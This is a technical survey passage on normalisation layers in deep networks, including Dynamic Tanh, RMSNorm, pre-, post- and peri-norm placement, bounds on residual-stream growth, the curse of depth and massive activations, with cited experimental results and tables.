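Each layer learns a single number α along with the usual gains and biases. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the output norm stays below √d × maxᵢ|γᵢ| + ‖β‖, the same bound as for layer normalisation. Each coordinate has a much lower bound of |γᵢ| + |βᵢ|.

Dynamic Tanh computes no statistics, which saves time but means it cannot adjust to the size of the input. With α = 0.5, gain 1 and no bias, an input of 0.1 stays small, at about 0.05, while 10 and 100 both become 1 to three decimal places.

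Before the gain is applied, RMSNorm maps each coordinate xᵢ of a d-dimensional vector to √d × xᵢ/√(xᵢ² + r), where r is the sum of the squares of the other coordinates. If r is replaced with a constant, each output becomes an S-shaped function of xᵢ alone and no longer depends on the rest of the vector. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates, and proposes a related function that handles outliers more like normalisation does.

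In the original experiments, Dynamic Tanh performed about as well as normalisation. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA language models, which normally use RMSNorm, on 200 billion tokens. With 7 billion parameters, the final loss was 1.60 with Dynamic Tanh and 1.59 with RMSNorm, and the Dynamic Tanh model ran about 8 per cent faster. With 70 billion parameters, both methods reached 1.45. Replacing normalisation with Dynamic Tanh also raised a large image classifier's accuracy from 83.1 to 83.6 per cent. When the researchers removed tanh but kept the scaling factor α, two image classifiers reached about 60 per cent accuracy and then diverged. Dynamic Tanh was less successful as a replacement for batch normalisation in older residual networks for images.

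Later results are mixed. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces tanh with the error function, a similar S-shaped curve, and reports better results than layer normalisation, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA. But *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) found that the error-function version did badly with the Muon optimiser, which made the weights grow 2.2 times faster and pushed about eight times as many activations into the flat part of the curve. Preventing this saturation closed about 49 per cent of the performance gap. A variant that also restored an estimate of the activations' scale closed about 84 per cent, which suggests that the lack of a scale measurement hurts performance separately from saturation.

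*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) found that Dynamic Tanh helped when models were large relative to their training data and hurt when data was abundant. Some LLaMA-style models collapsed, depending on the random seed. These experiments used at most 1.84 training tokens per parameter. Zhu and colleagues used about 3 to 29, and Dynamic Tanh still matched RMSNorm, so it doesn't always hurt when data is abundant.

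Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, put the measurement back. Their layer, Bounded Hyperbolic Tanh, computes

yᵢ = γᵢ tanh(λxᵢ/(κs)),

where s is the RMS of the example's features and λ and κ are constants, for example 1 and 10. At most 1 per cent of the features can then be larger than 10s, so at least 99 per cent of the inputs to tanh lie between −1 and 1, where the curve is still fairly steep. Because tanh never increases the size of a number, the output norm before the gain is at most λ√d/κ, a tenth of RMSNorm's.

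The table compares the four layers, all with gains of 1, no biases and no stabiliser. The last two columns give the first coordinate of the output.

| Layer | Limit on one coordinate | Output norm | Input (100, 0, 0, 0) | Input (0.1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | √(d − 1) | √d | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| RMSNorm | √d | √d | 2 | 2 |
| Dynamic Tanh, α = 0.5 | 1 | below √d | 1 | 0.05 |
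| Bounded Hyperbolic Tanh, λ = 1, κ = 10 | 1 | at most √d/10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Measuring s takes time, and a Transformer block usually normalises twice, so Byun and colleagues measure s exactly the first time and estimate it from the weights the second time. If the estimate is too low, the norm can exceed λ√d/κ, although tanh still limits every coordinate. Estimation errors can build up with depth, but measuring s exactly in the first two layers removes much of this error.

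Byun and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, once with each of three methods. The loss on held-out text was 2.802 with Bounded Hyperbolic Tanh, 2.877 with RMSNorm and 2.894 with Dynamic Tanh. The model generated 1,200 tokens per second with Bounded Hyperbolic Tanh, about 1.6 per cent more than with RMSNorm, and 1,352 with Dynamic Tanh.

In a shorter comparison of models with 3 billion parameters, Dynamic Tanh had a much higher loss (3.855) than RMSNorm (3.180) or Bounded Hyperbolic Tanh (3.107). Byun and colleagues attribute this to α, which cannot adjust to each input as activations grow with depth. Tuning may also explain part of the gap. They started α at 0.2 before attention (the part of a block that mixes information between tokens) and 0.05 elsewhere. Those values had worked best for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models tested by Zhu and colleagues,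 whose 7-billion-parameter model did best with 0.8 and 0.2.

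## How activations add up across layers

The bounds above apply to one normalised layer at a time, but a convergence proof needs totals over the whole network. Depth affects these totals through two sums. The first is the squared norm of the gradient, which has one term for each weight matrix, and each term contains a squared activation norm. The second is the residual stream, the vector that a residual network carries forward and to which every block adds its output.

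### The squared gradient, layer by layer

For a single example, let hᵢ be the vector that the weight matrix Wᵢ multiplies, and let δᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wᵢhᵢ, which is the backward signal from later layers. The derivative for each weight is one coordinate of δᵢ times one coordinate of hᵢ, so the squared derivatives over the whole matrix add up to ‖δᵢ‖²‖hᵢ‖². If δᵢ = (1, 2) and hᵢ = (3, 4), the four derivatives are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and their squares add up to 125, which is 5 × 25.

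Over all D weight matrices, the squared norm of the gradient is therefore

‖∇f‖² = ‖δ₁‖²‖h₁‖² + … + ‖δ_D‖²‖h_D‖².

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) uses this identity to compute the gradient norm of every example in a batch without building a separate gradient matrix for each. In Karimi and colleagues' theorem on noisy gradients, the constant C² bounds the average of the same quantity over examples.

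Suppose that every weight matrix reads a vector of d features straight after layer normalisation or RMSNorm, with gains of 1 and no biases. Then no ‖hᵢ‖² exceeds d, and

‖h₁‖² + … + ‖h_D‖² ≤ D × d.

A ReLU between the normalisation and the matrix can lower this total but cannot raise it. With batch normalisation, the bound holds during training for the average over the batch.

Without normalisation, the terms can grow geometrically. If the squared norm of the network's input is one unit and each of 50 layers multiplies the norm by 1.1, the squared norms of the layers' inputs are 1, 1.21, 1.46 and so on. They add up to (1.21⁵⁰ − 1)/0.21, or about 65,600 units, compared with 50 units in a normalised network. The last ten layers account for 85 per cent of the unnormalised total.

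This bound covers only the activations, and the backward signals δᵢ can still grow exponentially. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) points out that when activation norms stay steady across layers, any change in the size of the weight gradients from layer to layer comes from the backward signal alone.

Transformers complicate the formula because they apply the same matrix to every token, so the gradient for that matrix is a sum over tokens. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) explains that the squared norm of this sum includes a term for every pair of tokens, equal to the inner product of their inputs times the inner product of their backward signals. If T tokens have identical inputs and backward signals, the squared norm is T² times that of one token. Normalisation still limits the gradient's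 norm to √d times the sum of the norms of the tokens' backward signals.

The other complication is that some matrices in a Transformer multiply vectors that have not just been normalised. For example, the second matrix of a two-layer perceptron is applied to the output of the first. The norm of that output is at most √d times the first matrix's largest singular value, so the bound depends on the first matrix's weights but not on those of the layers before it.

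### Where the normalisation sits

In a residual network, it matters whether normalisation acts on the stream itself or only on the blocks that read from it. Write xₖ for the stream after k blocks, Fₖ for the k-th block and N for layer normalisation or RMSNorm. A Transformer layer makes two additions to the stream, one from attention and one from a two-layer perceptron, and here each counts as a block. There are three common arrangements:

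- Post-norm: xₖ = N(xₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(xₖ₋₁))
- Pre-norm: xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(N(xₖ₋₁))
- Peri-norm: xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + N(Fₖ(N(xₖ₋₁)))

The original Transformer of 2017 used post-norm, and pre-norm later became the standard. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) named a third arrangement, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. Developers of open models such as Google's Gemma 2 had already adopted it with little explanation. The paper's version also normalises the residual stream once at the start and once at the end.

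Post-norm normalises the residual stream after every addition, so with gains of 1 and no biases, the stream's norm is at most √d at any depth. Pre-norm and peri-norm do not normalise the running sum, but they do normalise each block's input. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) notes that under pre-norm, the RMS of attention's input stays below the largest absolute gain plus the largest absolute bias, however large the stream becomes.

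### A bound on the pre-norm stream

Applying the pre-norm formula repeatedly gives

x_D = x₀ + F₁(N(x₀)) + … + F_D(N(x_{D−1})).

Every block receives a point on the sphere of radius √d, or inside it if there is a stabiliser. Let Bₖ be the norm of the largest output that block k can produce from such points. This number depends on the block's own weights and not on the stream. Since the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms,

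‖x_D‖ ≤ ‖x₀‖ + B₁ + … + B_D.

If no Bₖ exceeds B, the stream's norm grows by at most B per block, and so at most linearly with depth. Without normalisation, a block's output can grow in proportion to the stream, and the bound becomes a product. If the norm of block k's output is at most sₖ times the norm of its input, the stream's norm is at most (1 + s₁) × … × (1 + s_D) times ‖x₀‖.

The largest output Bₖ is easy to bound for both kinds of Transformer block. A two-layer perceptron computes Vφ(Uz), where U and V are weight matrices with largest singular values s_U and s_V. ReLU and the similar function GELU never increase the size of a number, so the output norm is at most

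s_U × s_V × √d.

With 4,096 features and both singular values equal to 2, this bound is 256, which corresponds to an RMS of 4 if the output also has 4,096 coordinates. Offsets b after U and c after V raise the bound by s_V‖b‖ + ‖c‖. Many current language models use a gated perceptron, which computes two hidden vectors and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate before applying V. The norm of such a product is at most the product of the two norms, so the bound contains three singular values and a factor of d instead of √d. It rises to 32,768 in the same example if all three singular values are 2. The stream's bound is still linear in depth, but it is much looser.

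Attention computes a value vector for each token by multiplying the token's normalised vector by a matrix W_V. For each position, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. With one attention head, meaning one set of averages, the output for each token therefore has norm at most s_O × s_V × √d, where s_O and s_V are now the largest singular values of W_O and W_V. This bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens or on the matrices that determine the averaging weights. With several heads, the bound is the sum of the bounds for each head.

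In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) applies the same argument to a Transformer that repeats one block many times. In small models of this kind, the block's output had an RMS of about 1.0 to 1.2 once the state had settled. Worst-case bounds on whole networks can be far above the values that occur in practice. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer without layer normalisation. Its weight limits guaranteed only that its Lipschitz constant was below 10²⁶⁴, but its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

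### What the bound leaves open

The pre-norm bound includes the norm of the initial vector x₀. In a trained language model, x₀ comes from a finite table of token vectors, so its norm has a maximum. Networks that take arbitrary real numbers as input have no such limit. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) therefore distinguishes the stream, which normalisation inside the blocks doesn't bound on its own, from the vector that the output layer receives. Pre-norm Transformers usually normalise the stream again after the last block, which bounds that vector for every input to the network.

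The bound also depends on the weights, which can grow during training. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed training as a control problem in which the blocks steer the stream towards a target. They proved that without a constraint on the weights, the pre-norm problem has solutions with arbitrarily large block outputs. For training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, they derived an upper bound that grows exponentially with depth. The sum above gives a tighter bound when the weights and gains of all blocks stay below a common limit, because the stream then grows at most linearly. So if a trained pre-norm model shows exponential growth with depth, as Kim and colleagues report, its later blocks must have increasingly large weights or gains.

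Peri-norm removes the weight matrices from the bound, because it normalises each block's output before the addition. With output gains of 1 and no output biases,

‖x_D‖ ≤ ‖x₀‖ + D√d.

Kan and colleagues proved a version of the bound that includes gains and biases. For a Transformer of D layers, each with two blocks, the mean absolute activation after the last layer is at most the initial RMS plus 2D times the sum of the largest output gain and the largest output bias. The gains and biases can still grow in training, but each affects only one feature, and no product of matrices can amplify the residual stream.

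Kan and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model with pre-norm, peri-norm and no normalisation, running each version five times for 20,000 steps. One pre-norm run diverged with weight decay, and three diverged without it. No peri-norm run diverged in either case, while all five runs without normalisation did. Five runs are too few to estimate failure rates precisely, but the order of the three versions matches the bounds.

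### Adding up 64 blocks

The worst case in these bounds occurs when all the block outputs point in the same direction. The squared norm of a sum of vectors is the sum of their squared norms plus twice the sum of the inner products of all distinct pairs. Suppose 64 blocks each add a vector of RMS 1, ignoring the initial vector. If the vectors are orthogonal, the inner products are zero, so the stream has a mean square of 64 and an RMS of 8, compared with an RMS of 64 if the vectors are all equal. If the network divides the stream by its RMS after each addition, as post-norm does, the RMS is 1 in both cases.

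Even slight alignment between outputs raises the RMS considerably, because there are so many pairs. If each pair of outputs has a cosine of c, the mean square is 64 + 4,032c. A cosine of 0.01 raises the RMS from 8 to 10.2, and a cosine of 0.1 raises it to 21.6.

### Growth at initialisation

With random weights, block outputs are close to orthogonal. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) analyses residual networks whose blocks apply a ReLU and then one random weight matrix. The weights have variance 2/n, which keeps the signal steady in a plain ReLU network. Each block's output then has the same variance as the stream it reads. The output is also uncorrelated with the stream, because the new weights have mean zero, so the variances add. Without normalisation, the stream's variance therefore doubles at every block and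 grows exponentially with depth.

If the block first applies batch normalisation, its output has a variance of about 1 however large the stream is. The stream's variance then rises by about 1 per block, to roughly k after k blocks. De and Smith confirmed both patterns in freshly initialised networks. In a convolutional network given CIFAR-10 images, the growth was also linear, at slightly less than 1 per block.

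*Beyond BatchNorm* (Lubana, Dick and Tanaka, 2021) extended the linear result to layer normalisation and several related methods that normalise activations. In a 56-layer residual network, the variance rose linearly, dropped where the network shrinks its images, and then rose linearly again. Methods that normalise the weights instead preserve the variance within each block, so the block's output is as large as the stream, and adding it doubles the variance at each block.

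One of these methods, weight normalisation, kept failing even when Lubana and colleagues multiplied the block outputs by zero at the start. The network applied its ReLU after the addition, along with a correction factor of about 1.71 for the variance that ReLU removes. This factor therefore enlarged the stream at every block, with no weight matrix to shrink it again. Moving the ReLU into the block stopped the growth.

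*Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the size of the signal through every component of a Transformer, accounting for correlations between tokens that earlier work had ignored. It predicts that the variance grows linearly with depth in pre-norm models, and checks this on a 192-layer model at initialisation. In tests at depths up to 768 layers, the formulas were within 10 per cent of the measured values. *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (2024) proves the corresponding result for norms. Each random Transformer layer adds an amount proportional to d to the stream's squared norm, so the norm grows like the square root of depth.

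*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the variance grows exponentially in Transformers without normalisation, by a factor of 1 + c per layer, where c is positive and depends on the nonlinearity. Removing the residual connections as well makes the variance shrink exponentially instead.

Under peri-norm, every block output has nearly the same variance, so Kim and colleagues expect the stream's variance to rise by a constant amount per block. The table compares the four cases, assuming gains of 1, no biases and an initial RMS of 1. The last column gives the worst case for fixed weights.

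| Arrangement | Mean square after D blocks at initialisation | RMS after 64 blocks at initialisation | Largest possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | about 2ᴰ | about 4 billion | ‖x₀‖ × (1 + s₁) × … × (1 + s_D) |
| Pre-norm | about D | about 8 | ‖x₀‖ + B₁ + … + B_D |
| Peri-norm | about D | about 8 | ‖x₀‖ + D√d |
| Post-norm | 1 | 1 | √d |

### Scaling the additions

A network can also limit the growth of the residual stream by scaling each block's output before adding it. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) analysed Transformers without normalisation that scale these outputs by a constant α. In their simplified model, each block multiplies the stream's expected squared norm by at most 1 + α². With D blocks and α = 1/√D, the expected squared norm grows by a total factor of less than e, about 2.72, at any depth.

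Kedia and colleagues multiply the stream by λ and the block's output by β before adding them, with λ² + β² = 1, so that two uncorrelated vectors of variance 1 add up to a vector of variance 1. They set β² to a small constant divided by the number of layers. With a constant of 2 and 64 layers, for example, the stream is multiplied by 0.984 and the block's output by 0.177. In trained models, the outputs correlate positively with the stream, so the variance does rise, but with a constant of 2 it never exceeded 30 in their experiments, even with 768 layers.

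A large language model from November 2026 uses a scale that changes with depth. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters and 52 layers. It uses peri-norm, under the name SandwichNorm, together with what the company calls a depth-scaled residual connection. If h₁, …, hₙ are the first n vectors added to the stream, the stream is

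xₙ = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/√n.

The model does not have to store all n vectors, because the same stream follows from the previous one:

xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) × xₙ₋₁ + hₙ/√n.

At the 64th addition, the model multiplies the stream by 0.992 and adds one eighth of the new output. If the outputs are orthogonal and all have RMS c, the stream has RMS c at every depth. Reflection AI states this assumption, and the guarantee is weaker without it. If the outputs are all identical, the stream's RMS after n additions is c√n, which is 8c for 64 blocks, compared with 64c for a plain sum.

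The output gains start at 1/√52, or about 0.14. The 52 layers have two blocks each, making 104 blocks. With orthogonal outputs of that size, a plain sum would reach an RMS of about 1.4, whereas the scaled stream stays near 0.14. Reflection AI observed that this can make early-layer activations quite small, but found that it did not interfere with learning.

Dividing the stream by √n barely changes what the blocks compute. RMSNorm cancels any common factor in its input, apart from the effect of the stabiliser, so every block receives the same vector as it would from the plain sum. The division helps because smaller numbers are less likely to overflow or lose precision.

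A looped Transformer like Buehlmaier's can bound its state even in the worst case by discarding part of it on each pass. If each pass keeps a fraction ρ of the state and adds an output of norm at most B, the state's norm never exceeds its initial norm plus B/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the limit is the initial norm plus 10B, however many passes the model makes. But early outputs fade, and after 50 passes only about half a per cent of an output's original contribution remains.

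### The shrinking influence of late blocks

As the stream grows, each new block changes its direction less. Suppose again that all outputs are orthogonal and have RMS 1. The 64th block adds its vector to a stream of RMS √63, which turns the stream by about 7 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for the second block. Normalisation removes the stream's length before the next block, so this angle determines how much that block's input changes.

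Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ResiDual*, made this precise for block outputs that are independent normal random vectors of equal variance. From one block to the next, each coordinate of the normalised stream changes by a random amount with variance

2/(√k(√(k − 1) + √k)),

which is close to 1/k for large k. The typical change is therefore about 1/√k. At block 64 it is 0.125, and at block 100 it is 0.1.

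De and Smith think the same effect is the main reason normalised residual networks train well. A block that contributes only 1/(k + 1) of the variance leaves the signal almost unchanged, so a network of such blocks at first behaves like a much shallower one. To test this, they removed batch normalisation and multiplied each block's output by a learned number with a chosen starting value. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them with networks that divide every sum by √2, which also keeps the variance steady. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

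| Version, with D blocks | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Multiplier starting at 1/√D | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Every sum divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |
| Multiplier starting at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |

Dividing by √2 after each block keeps the size of the activations steady, but each division halves the squared size of everything that earlier blocks contributed. After ten more blocks, the squared size of a block's contribution is about a thousandth of what it was. Post-norm shrinks earlier contributions at the same rate at initialisation when the block outputs are as large as the residual stream.

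Some loss of influence is unavoidable in a stream of fixed size. If the final stream has RMS 1 and is a sum of D orthogonal vectors of RMS 1 with coefficients c₁, …, c_D, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so their average is 1/D. Pre-norm followed by a final normalisation gives all 64 blocks the same coefficient, 1/8. Post-norm gives the last block 0.71 and the first block about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Xie and colleagues run a post-norm stream alongside a pre-norm sum and add them at the end, which outperformed either method alone on several translation benchmarks.

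Because late blocks change the activations only slightly, a deep model may waste some of its layers. Researchers found that they could remove almost half the layers of Llama-2-70B, an 80-layer language model from 2023, by cutting from the deeper part, before its accuracy at answering questions fell much. Kedia and colleagues later used the linear growth of variance to explain this result.

A late block can regain its influence by producing a larger output. Franke and colleagues calculate that after L independent contributions of norm 1, a new block needs an output of norm about √L to overwrite the stream. They expect training to push later blocks toward larger outputs, which would make the stream grow faster than it does at initialisation.

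## How activation size grows during training despite normalisation

The linear growth that Kedia and colleagues derived for pre-norm holds at initialisation, when random weights give every block's output about the same size, but training removes that condition. Pre-norm fixes the length of each block's input vector, but the size of what the block adds to the residual stream depends on its gains and weights, which can keep growing. In trained models, the stream grows much faster with depth than at initialisation. Researchers disagree about whether this does any harm.

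### How blocks come to write more

The gain acts between the normalisation and the block's first weight matrix, so doubling every gain has the same effect as doubling that matrix. In a two-layer perceptron with a ReLU and no offsets, the output doubles. In a gated perceptron whose gate is a ReLU, both hidden vectors double, so the output quadruples.

Weight decay limits the growth of the weight matrices, but developers typically exempt the gains from it, as Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Franke and colleagues suspected the gains for a similar reason. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) have since examined the gains of 16 open language models from nine families in *LayerRoPE*, and found that those in front of the perceptron grow with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, these gains rise almost steadily from layer to layer, and about 99 per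 cent of the coordinates follow the same curve.

The stream grows much faster across depth if block outputs grow in proportion to it. Suppose the stream starts at RMS 1 and every output is orthogonal to it. If each output has RMS 0.5, the mean square rises by 0.25 per block and reaches 17 after 64 blocks. If each output has half the stream's current RMS, the mean square rises by 25 per cent per block and reaches about 1.6 million, an RMS of about 1,260. The 64th block must then produce an output of RMS 564, over a thousand times larger than the first block's.

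Late blocks matter more in the fast-growing stream. Each block turns that stream by 27 degrees, whereas the 64th block turns the slow-growing stream by only 7 degrees. Fast growth therefore doesn't weaken late blocks by itself, but it does if their outputs point along the stream, because such outputs lengthen the stream without turning it.

### Measurements from initialisation to the trained model

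Kim and colleagues trained language models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each. They used post-norm, pre-norm and peri-norm, with five random seeds. They then ran 1,000 text samples through the models and measured the variance of the stream's coordinates, which is close to their mean square when they average about zero.

Under pre-norm, the variance rose roughly linearly with depth at initialisation. As training went on, the rise became exponential and the variance reached extremely large values. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this change appeared within the first 6.3 billion tokens. Under post-norm, the variance stayed roughly constant across both depth and training, and under peri-norm it grew moderately. All three model sizes showed the same pattern.

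The table gives the average loss on held-out text after training.

| Parameters | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Peri-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

Post-norm kept activation size the steadiest but had by far the highest loss, so a constant activation size is not enough for good training. Peri-norm beat pre-norm by an average of two to three points across five benchmarks. Its true advantage is probably larger, because Kim and colleagues excluded runs that diverged, most of which used pre-norm.

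When the output gains of a peri-norm model are fixed at 1, every block adds a vector of the same size to the residual stream. Models trained this way still had fewer sudden jumps in the gradient and a lower loss than pre-norm models, so most of the benefit came from normalising the outputs. Learnable gains lowered the loss slightly further. With fixed gains, deeper blocks contributed less to the stream, as one would expect when the outputs stay the same size and the stream grows.

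Some developers of large models normalise block outputs for the same reason. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report on a large language model, attributes unstable training to the fluctuating size of pre-norm block outputs. Its model normalises these outputs, with smaller initial gains the deeper the network.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the later layers of pre-norm language models contribute so little because the residual stream grows. They call this weakness the curse of depth.

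One test was to remove a single layer at a time and run the model again without further training. In several pre-norm models, removing a layer beyond the 18th barely changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Another test measured the angle between the residual stream's values at different depths, as a fraction of 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B, this angle fell below 0.2, or 36 degrees, after the 18th layer. In LLaMA2-13B, it was close to zero over the last third of the network.

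In BERT-Large, a post-norm model from 2018, the pattern was reversed, and the late layers mattered most. Since BERT differs from the other models in many ways, Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised, and found the same contrast. In the pre-norm model, the final layer's variance rose from single digits early in training to about 175, while the variance in shallow layers stayed fairly stable.

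Their theory assumes that the weights and the stream's coordinates are independent normal variables with mean zero. If σₖ² is the stream's variance at layer k, it grows roughly as

σₖ₊₁² = σₖ²(1 + c/σₖ),

where c depends on the size of the weights. Sun and colleagues conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

The exponential limit is loose if c is the same in every layer. The formula then adds cσₖ to the variance at each layer, which raises σ by about c/2. After L layers, σ is about cL/2 and the variance is about c²L²/4. The norm grows linearly with depth, as in the worst-case bound for pre-norm. Exponential growth requires c to increase with depth.

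Sun and colleagues explain the weak layers through the Jacobian, which for a pre-norm block is the identity matrix plus a term proportional to the block's weights and inversely proportional to σ. If the stream grows and the weights don't, this term vanishes and the block passes its input on almost unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, the measured Jacobians approached the identity in deep layers.

This explanation fits slow growth better than exponential growth. When outputs grow as fast as the stream, the weights grow along with σ and the second term need not shrink. Fast growth with small angles suggests that late outputs point largely along the stream, or that a few tokens with huge activations dominate the average variance.

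### LayerNorm Scaling

To limit the growth, Sun and colleagues divide the output of each normalisation by the square root of the layer's number:

N(x)/√k.

Blocks in layer 16, for example, read a vector of RMS 1/4. They call the method LayerNorm Scaling.

Its effect on the bounds is easiest to see with one block per layer. For attention, or a ReLU perceptron without offsets, the largest possible output shrinks by the same factor as the input. If that output was at most B before, the 64 blocks together can now add at most

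B(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√64) = 14.6B

to the stream's norm, compared with 64B. With random weights and orthogonal outputs of RMS 1/√k, the mean square after 64 blocks is 4.7 instead of 64.

At initialisation, however, the method makes late blocks weaker. The 64th block adds a vector of RMS 1/8 to a stream of RMS 2.2, which changes the stream's direction by 3.3 degrees, compared with about 7 under ordinary pre-norm. Any strengthening of late layers must come from training. Training can also cancel the scaling, since a gain of √k restores ordinary pre-norm. The method therefore changes where training starts and how strongly each update acts, but not which functions the network can represent.

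In the 130-million-parameter model, LayerNorm Scaling kept the final layer's variance at about 25 instead of 175. Removing deep layers lowered accuracy more than it did without the scaling, so these layers were contributing more. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in this model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens ended with a loss of 2.50 instead of 2.69. The small language model in *IMU-1* (2026) also uses the method.

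Lower variance explains at most part of these gains. Sun and colleagues also tried scaled initialisation, which starts the perceptrons' weights smaller in deeper networks. The final layer's variance still reached about 175 during training, but perplexity in a 250-million-parameter model fell from 21.92 to 20.98. LayerNorm Scaling reached 20.35, so scaled initialisation achieved 60 per cent of the improvement without preventing the growth. Using both gave 20.79, worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone.

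Where the scaling factor is applied also matters. In an image classifier, scaling the normalised input lowered accuracy from 67.9 to 66.4 per cent, while scaling the block's output raised it to 68.8 per cent.

### Lower variance can go too far

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-norm models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best-fitting linear map raised the loss by more than 10 per cent. All 12 layers were effective in the shallowest model, but only 18 of 32 were in the deepest. (These counts come from their results table; their text gives somewhat lower fractions.) Variance in the last layer rose with depth. The extra layers were inefficient but still useful, since the number of effective layers also rose and perplexity fell from 13.72 to 13.47.

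They then looked for ordinary design choices that reduce the variance. Weight decay gives the clearest comparison, because only one setting changes. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, stronger decay lowered the last layer's variance throughout, but the model performed best with moderate decay.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Fraction of effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.75 |
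| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 15.55 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 773.42 | 0.63 |

As the training texts got longer, perplexity again fell at first, from 18.51 with 256 tokens per text to 14.51 with 2,048. It then rose to 16.30 with 8,192, although the variance kept falling.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many perceptrons, had between a third and a sixth of the variance of ordinary models that use as many parameters per token. In the larger mixture-of-experts model, 94 per cent of layers were effective, compared with 81 per cent in its ordinary counterpart. But it also had about seven times as many parameters in total, so lower variance may not be the reason it did better.

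### Massive activations

Some of the growth is in massive activations, a handful of coordinates far larger than the rest. By the usual definition, from 2024, a massive activation exceeds 100 in size and is at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations mostly appear at a single token, often the first in the text, and barely change with the text's content.

Very large activations are linked to how attention works. Attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put the unneeded weight on a token with little content, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

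Normalisation turns a token with one very large coordinate into an almost constant vector. Suppose 4,095 of its 4,096 coordinates have size 1 and the last is 1,000. The RMS is 15.7, so RMSNorm reduces the large coordinate to 63.9, just below the cap of 64, and all the others to 0.06. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever information the small coordinates carry. Making the large coordinate ten times larger would hardly change the block's input, so the forward pass does little to limit further growth. In the backward pass, a large RMS reduces the gradient that reaches the token, which may be why the growth is useful.

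McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed these coordinates through training in a 51-million-parameter model and in Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. Three training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in random seed had none of their top three coordinates in common. In the run that the researchers followed closely, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so.

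Weight decay limits how large they get. Each update changes the weights w that write to a coordinate by

w ← w − η(g + λw),

where g is the gradient, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The weights grow if the gradient pushes them outward by a larger fraction of their size than λ. In Pythia, the raw gradients push with a strength of only about 0.0001, far below the decay of 0.01. But the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running measure of its own recent size, which amplifies small gradients that persist. After this step, the push on the large coordinates exceeds the decay.

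McClendon and colleagues tested the role of decay directly by continuing to train the small model from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation size kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11 per cent at a constant step size and by 18 per cent when the step size also shrank. In separate runs, the peak size of the massive activation varied roughly as 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves it. With no decay, the size had not peaked by the end of the run.

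The largest coordinate seems to matter mainly through its contribution to the token's RMS. The researchers enlarged either the largest coordinate alone or the top 16 together, with the same increase in RMS in both cases. Further training removed 73 per cent of the excess in the first case and 71 per cent in the second. They tested this on the small model, where several coordinates are of similar size. The result may not hold for fully trained Pythia models, where a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

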